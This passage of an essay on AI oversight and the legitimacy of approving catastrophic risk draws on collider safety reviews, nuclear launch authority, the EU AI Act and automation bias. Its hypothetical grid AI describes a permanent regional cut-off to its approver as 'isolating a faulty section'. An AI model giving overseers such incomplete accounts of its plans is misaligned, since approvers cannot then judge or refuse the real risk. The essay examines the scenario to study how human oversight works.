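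CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, published a similar safety review in 2008 for its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). This time the main fear was that a microscopic black hole might swallow the earth. The cosmic-ray argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the earth, while one made by the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Giddings and Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. Such stars have survived for a very long time, which seems to rule out a black hole that could quickly destroy the earth. Their survival is also better evidence than the earth's, because nobody would be here to observe the result if the earth had been destroyed.

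### When the safety argument might be wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of a chance of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that nobody should take such a number at face value, because it is the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound, and arguments sometimes have hidden flaws.

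Let X be the catastrophe and A the case where the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

The expert's calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of a catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, making the overall risk about a thousand times higher than the expert reported.

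| Reported risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |

The second row shows that a far more impressive calculation makes almost no difference if the argument is just as likely to be flawed.

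A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the bomb was three times as powerful as Los Alamos scientists had predicted, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute to the explosion. Ord thinks this makes it hard to be confident that the earlier ignition calculation had less than a 1 percent chance of a major error.

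The third column is harder to estimate, and a physicist could reasonably object to the figure of one in a thousand, because most mistakes in a safety argument don't mean the world is in danger. In the last row, where a flaw is almost no evidence of danger, the expert's figure is roughly right. Bethe's confidence makes sense on this view, since he thought basic physics ruled out ignition whatever the details of the calculation.

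A second argument can greatly reduce the risk if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk in the first row falls to about two in a billion. The study of dense stars was valuable partly for this reason, though two arguments by people who share the same theory are never fully independent.

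An approver can use this reasoning without following the calculation. If the grid AI reports a one-in-a-billion chance that cutting off the north will ruin the whole grid, the engineer can ask how often its earlier safety arguments contained a serious error. She can also ask whether anyone has reached the same answer by a different method.

### What the courts decided

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the American government from helping with the LHC until it had done more safety work. The judge dismissed the case because the United States was paying only a small part of the cost and didn't control the project, so American environmental law didn't apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, but mainly because Wagner lacked standing. Standing is the right to bring a lawsuit, and it usually requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court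 can remedy. The court held that a speculative fear of future harm didn't qualify, and that the American government couldn't stop CERN anyway.

European courts didn't stop the collider either. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in August 2008. Germany's constitutional court rejected a complaint in 2010 because the woman who brought it hadn't given a coherent account of how the disaster would happen.

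These decisions were defensible, since judges can't halt an experiment whenever someone imagines a catastrophe. But none of these courts held a full hearing on whether the safety argument might be flawed. A judge could examine that question without being a physicist, for example by asking who had checked the work and what they stood to gain.

The people who sued lacked legal standing to challenge the risk, but that doesn't show that CERN had the right to accept it for them. CERN had more authority than the Trinity scientists, because its twenty member governments, all European, had publicly agreed to build the collider. People elsewhere had no such representation.

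### From expertise to authority

Estlund, the philosopher who named the expert/boss fallacy, agrees that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better. But he thinks authority needs a justification that everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and a group selected for its knowledge may share a bias that nobody has noticed. The collider reviewers knew the most about the physics, but most of them belonged to a profession that wanted the experiments to go ahead, so an outsider could accept their competence and still refuse to let them decide for her.

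Estlund still thinks knowledge matters, because a legitimate procedure has to tend toward good decisions as well as treat people equally. A coin toss does treat them equally, but he thinks it would be a poor basis for authority because its decisions would be no better than chance.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies imposing a risk on someone. One answer is consent. A surgeon may risk a patient's life because the patient has agreed, and someone who accepts a risk only to herself doesn't have to justify it to anyone else. But consent can't work for risks to the whole public. If everyone had to agree and only one person in a million refused, 8,000 people could each veto every power station, airline and vaccine programme. Doing nothing also puts people at risk, and not everyone has consented to that either.

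Sven Ove Hansson avoids this problem by looking at how people exchange risks. He holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but most of them gain from being able to drive. Rolling power cuts on the grid would be a fair exchange if every region took its turn. Permanently cutting off the north so that everyone else keeps electricity would be much harder to defend, unless the north received something of comparable value.

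A legislature or regulator can also authorise a risk without asking each person, provided it hears those affected, gives reasons and answers to people who can replace it. Most countries decide on reactors and medicines this way. It works less well when the danger extends to people abroad or people not yet born, because they can't vote anybody out. Truman could claim to act for Americans, but if the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, it would have killed people in every country.

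A low tolerance for catastrophic risk can lead to the same paralysis as requiring everyone's consent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, somebody could block almost anything by claiming a large enough disaster. It replies that this objection doesn't apply to AI at present, because the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are very far from tiny. That reply works only if the claims have some basis. An approver who gave equal weight to every imaginable disaster could neither approve nor refuse safely, since refusing might cause one too.

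### One operator and the public

The engineer's authority to run the grid comes from her company, which the law allows to operate. If a regulator had heard from people in the north and then decided when a company may permanently disconnect a region, the engineer could apply that decision with the regulator's authority. Without such a decision, her approval shows only that one employee agreed to put thousands of strangers at risk.

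A second engineer might catch a mistake, which is why some laws require two people to check a machine's result. But adding him doesn't give either of them the right to decide for the north. He would make the decision more legitimate only if he represented people she doesn't, for example because the northern councils had appointed him.

A public body can supply the missing authority if it represents the people at risk and has the power to say no. It needs honest information and reviewers who don't depend on the company, but it doesn't have to predict the grid's behavior better than the AI does. There may be no time to consult it during a cascading failure, so it would have to set the rules beforehand.

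Kent proposed something similar for physics. He wanted society to agree on acceptable risk limits well before any risky experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate about whether it met them. Publishing the limits would let people object before anyone had spent billions on a machine. But a limit isn't enough if the AI also calculates the risk. A rule that allows a cut-off when the risk is below one in a billion should also require independent evidence that the calculation is sound.

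It also matters who writes the criteria. Under the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers of the most capable models define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk and share them with the EU's AI Office. Officials can then examine the criteria, but the company that wants to release the model still proposes how much risk the public should accept.

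The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public buy-in. Because these are separate requirements, even a unanimous panel of experts couldn't authorise the project alone. The statement doesn't explain how to measure public support or whether one country's support would be enough, and any institution that applied it would have to settle both questions.

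Competition makes it harder to wait for such permission. In a comment on the 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao feared that rivalry with China would lead developers to take excessive risks, and compared this with the decision to go ahead with Trinity. The comparison overstates how seriously the scientists still took atmospheric ignition by 1945. But Trinity is a good example of rivalry leading people to decide for the world in secret.

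### Approving something one doesn't understand

To give meaningful approval, the engineer has to know that the plan would permanently cut off the north, how likely it is to fail and how reliable that estimate is. She doesn't have to follow the mathematics behind the forecast, just as the man deciding about a biopsy doesn't. But unlike him, she also needs authority from the people who would bear the risk.

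If the approver can't tell a good plan from a bad one and has no independent help, her decision is no better than chance, so it fails Estlund's test even if she is the right person to make it. An outside review could make the whole procedure better than chance, even if her own judgement added nothing. She could then reasonably approve a plan because it had passed that review, much as a minister can approve a medicine without being a chemist.

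The engineer's approval can't cover a danger that nobody has told her about. If nobody mentioned ignition to Roosevelt or Truman, neither president accepted that risk for the country, although both approved the test. Similarly, if the AI asks the engineer to let it "isolate a faulty section" and she agrees, she hasn't agreed to leave the north permanently without power.

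## Laws that require a human decision

A law can give an approver the authority that the grid engineer lacks, but not the ability to judge what she approves. Governments have called for a human to decide on the use of nuclear weapons, a decision a leader might face once. The European Union requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, some of which people will use every day.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

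On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The readout doesn't define human control or mention any way to check for it.

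Congress addressed the subject a month later in section 1638 of its annual defence act. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section, under which AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section is a statement of policy, so it doesn't ban any particular system.

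The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025) demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

The Lima statement covers the leader's decision, and the quoted part of section 1638 covers how people carry it out. The resolution also covers the systems the leader relies on to know what is happening. That matters because AI can influence a decision without making it. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces described AI as integral to how his command interprets vast amounts of data.

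The United Nations reported that the resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The resolution itself mentions a British and French policy of human involvement in all actions critical to decisions about nuclear weapons, so a vote against it doesn't mean that a state wants machines to decide.

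Congress was still debating a firmer rule in late 2026. A bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed in March would forbid the military from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with essentially the same ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July while the Senate's was stuck, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include limits on AI, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. At the United Nations that week, India said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop"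 AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

### What a president can decide in a few minutes

Former officials and launch officers have described the American procedure in outline. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps 15 minutes or less. Satellites detect the launch, officers compare it with radar data, and a senior commander briefs the president by phone. Those steps, and the time needed to send an order, might leave the president around six minutes to decide, and less in a submarine attack.

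An aide carries a briefcase containing prepared attack options, and the president carries a card of codes. To order an attack, the president chooses an option and reads out a code to prove their identity. Officers then send a short coded order to the crews. Land-based missiles could launch within minutes, and nobody could recall them.

The president therefore works from a summary of the warning and a list of options that planners wrote long before. There is no time to check the satellite data, but a president could still ask whether the attack makes political sense, as Petrov did, and whether retaliation is worth its consequences. Waiting is also less dangerous than the time pressure suggests, because missile submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and could retaliate later. But waiting risks losing the land-based missiles, and perhaps the president.

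If an AI interpreted the data, wrote the summary and ranked the options, the president would still make the decision, so a human would decide, as the Lima statement requires. But the president would be in much the same position as the engineer who has only the AI's account of its own plan.

An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. This authority dates from President Truman, who wanted civilians to control the bomb. Pairs of officers further down the chain confirm that an order is genuine, but not that it is wise. They must refuse an illegal order, and General John Hyten, who then commanded the nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would tell the president if an order was illegal. But military lawyers review the prepared options in advance, so officers would have few grounds for refusing an order to use one.

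Defenders of the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike argue that requiring a second person's approval could delay retaliation, weaken deterrence and let an unelected official block an elected president. Critics reply that one person may be mistaken or unstable, and that the need for speed mostly disappears if the United States is striking first. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that a first-use order should also require the defence secretary to certify that it is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal.

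Adding a second approver seems sensible when a country isn't under attack, because there is usually time to ask. The second person should also contribute something different. A defence secretary who has heard the same briefing as the president brings a different temperament but little new information, while an attorney general would examine a question the president may not have considered.

The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office argues that the decision to launch nuclear weapons should stay "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". Such a rule keeps the decision with a person whom American voters elected and who can apply human values to it, but it does little to catch an error in the warning of an attack.

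### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, so it would probably cover the grid AI. The company that develops a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The organisation that uses it must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The overseer must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

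| Ability | Example on the grid |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Knowing that its forecasts go wrong in ice storms |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remembering that she tends to accept its plans |
| Interpret its output correctly | Realising that "isolate a faulty section" means a permanent cut-off |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Refusing the cut-off |
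| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Pressing a stop button that leaves the grid stable |

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and the engineer doesn't have to predict consequences as well as the AI does. She has to be aware of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it. On the grid, overriding the AI can't undo the destruction of equipment, so it helps only if she can do it beforehand. During a cascade, there may be no safe state to stop in.

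These duties would have applied to most high-risk systems from August 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as electricity supply, and the later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Article 14 may not apply to many AI agents, since Gardhouse and colleagues find that agents aren't necessarily high-risk under the Act. They also consider the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

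### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 contains one strict approval rule, which covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on a security camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

This rule is mainly for catching errors. The second checker helps only by catching what the first one misses, as when a person approves commands that Claude Code's classifier has already checked.

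Having a second person check a face match may not add much, because the software selects faces that look alike, so a false match will often convince both people. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to decide which of eight faces suggested by the software, if any, matched a photo. With adult faces, participants were wrong more than half the time. Passport officers did no better than students, but specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better. Training therefore seems to matter more than adding another person.

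Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft in 2020 after a face search returned his old driving-licence photo as a possible match. A state police examiner had passed the match on as a lead, and a security contractor then picked Williams out of a set of photos. She hadn't witnessed the theft and had only watched the security video used for the search. Two people had supported the identification, but neither had independent evidence.

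If lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate, they can also waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

### Whether people can do what the law assigns them

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe this oversight and concluded that people are generally unable to perform it. They often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and they may override correct outputs.

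Green's second criticism is that such policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a secret commercial formula for predicting reoffending when sentencing. The court required written warnings about the formula's limits and relied on judges' discretion, but nobody first had to show that judges could recognise a bad score.

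Green wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable for the job and that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public would then review the evidence. The grid company would have to test whether engineers can tell good cut-offs from bad ones before it relied on their approval.

One reply is that oversight fails when organisations don't give people what they need. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions: power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Training, time and better displays can help with all four. But the engineer may still lack the knowledge she needs, however well the company supports her. She can then meet the other three conditions and still approve a disastrous forecast.

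Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The easiest form of oversight is taking over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Detecting the AI's errors is harder, and getting the human and AI to do better together than either would alone is harder still. An engineer who can run the grid by hand may manage the first but not the other two.

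They also recommend spreading oversight across several people. One person can watch the system as it runs, others can look for patterns over weeks and retrain it, and compliance staff can enforce the rules. This works well for the coding agents, which make thousands of similar decisions. It helps less with a permanent cut-off, since the first mistake may do all the damage before anyone can find a pattern. The framework leaves open what should happen when effective oversight is impossible.

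These replies don't really contradict Green. They describe what an organisation would have to provide, and he wants proof that it has provided it. If an approver can't judge consequences, a law that requires her signature without that proof may be worse than no requirement, because it gives other people a reason to stop checking.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish writes that operators who take the blame when an automated system fails are like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

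One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They then made the accident worse by reducing the emergency water supply. Early accounts put much of the blame on them, though their instruments had misled them.

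In 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver was looking at her phone and could probably have prevented the crash if she had been watching the road. But Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and reduced the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame, but that doesn't explain why only she was criminally charged.

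### What an uninformed signature can carry

Calling the engineer accountable for the cut-off can mean that she deserves blame for choosing it. That is fair only if she knew, or should have known, what she was choosing and could have refused. She is to blame if she skipped a page of the plan that would have shown her the loss was permanent. But she can't fairly be blamed for a wrong forecast if no amount of reading would have let her judge it.

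She may still be at fault for making a false statement, if the form said she had assessed the plan and she signed it knowing that she couldn't. When waiting is safe, she should say that she can't judge the plan, but during a cascade she may have no good way to do that.

Accountability can also mean a duty to explain what happened and repair the damage, which doesn't depend on foresight. Employers routinely pay for harm that their employees cause, even if no manager knew about it. The engineer can explain what was on her screen and why she relied on the AI, but not why the AI preferred that plan. Only the company can keep the records needed for a full explanation or afford to rebuild the connection.

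A legislature could give the company that duty without requiring sign-off. A signature does at least give the northerners somebody to question first, which helps when several companies develop and deploy an agent and each is responsible for only part of it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. But a named company contact would be just as useful.

The managers who set up the approval step are responsible for how they did it. They chose the engineer, decided what she would see and gave her four minutes to answer. They had months in which they could have tested whether she would recognise a bad plan. Her ignorance doesn't excuse them, because it is evidence that they set up the step badly.

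| Kind of accountability | What it needs | Can an uninformed signature carry it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the choice | Knowledge of what she chose and a real chance to refuse | No, though she may be at fault for pretending to have checked |
| Duty to explain | Records and access to the system | Only her own part |
| Duty to repair | Money and authority | No, but her employer can, with or without her signature |
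| Responsibility for the approval step | A say in how it works | Only if she helped to design it |

Voters might be unable to hold a president accountable for approving a nuclear launch, because there might be no election after a nuclear war. It makes more sense to hold presidents accountable in peacetime for the warning systems, prepared options and launch rules they accept. Presidents have time to understand those decisions and can defend them to voters.

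### Whether a named approver takes more care

Naming an approver could be worthwhile if it makes her more careful beforehand, even if blaming her afterwards is unfair. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides some evidence that it can, from a flight-simulation experiment in which an automated aid sometimes made mistakes. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who didn't. But the participants had reliable gauges to check the aid against, which an approver of a flagged action may not have.

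Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful, and the company penalises an engineer who approves it. Checking a plan takes effort worth 1 to her. Refusing one costs her 3, because she has to argue with her managers. One engineer's checks catch 80 percent of harmful plans, while another's catch none. Each does whatever costs her least on average:

| Penalty | Engineer whose checks catch 80% | Engineer whose checks catch none |
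|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Approves without checking (1, compared with 1.2 for checking) | Approves without checking (1) |
| 5,000 | Checks (2, compared with 3 for refusing) | Refuses everything (3, compared with 5 for approving) |

The larger penalty makes the capable engineer do her job, but the other engineer protects herself by refusing good and bad plans alike, which is no more useful than a ban. If her managers make refusing even more unpleasant, raising the burden on her above 5, she goes back to approving everything.

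Faced with the same penalty, the company could pay for an independent test, give the engineer more time or withdraw a system that nobody can check. It has less reason to do any of this if it can shift the blame to her, so liability should fall mainly on the organisation whenever the approver can't judge the plan.

American financial law holds a named person responsible without assuming that they have checked everything. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive of a public company must certify its financial reports. The executive can't personally verify thousands of entries, so he or she must also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and certify having evaluated them. Unlike checking every entry, arranging these controls is something the executive has the time and power to do. Studies disagree about how much certification has improved company accounts.

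The head of the grid company could sign a similar statement before the AI goes into use. In it, the executive would report the share of planted errors that the engineers caught in an independent test and accept responsibility for relying on those engineers, even if they had caught none.
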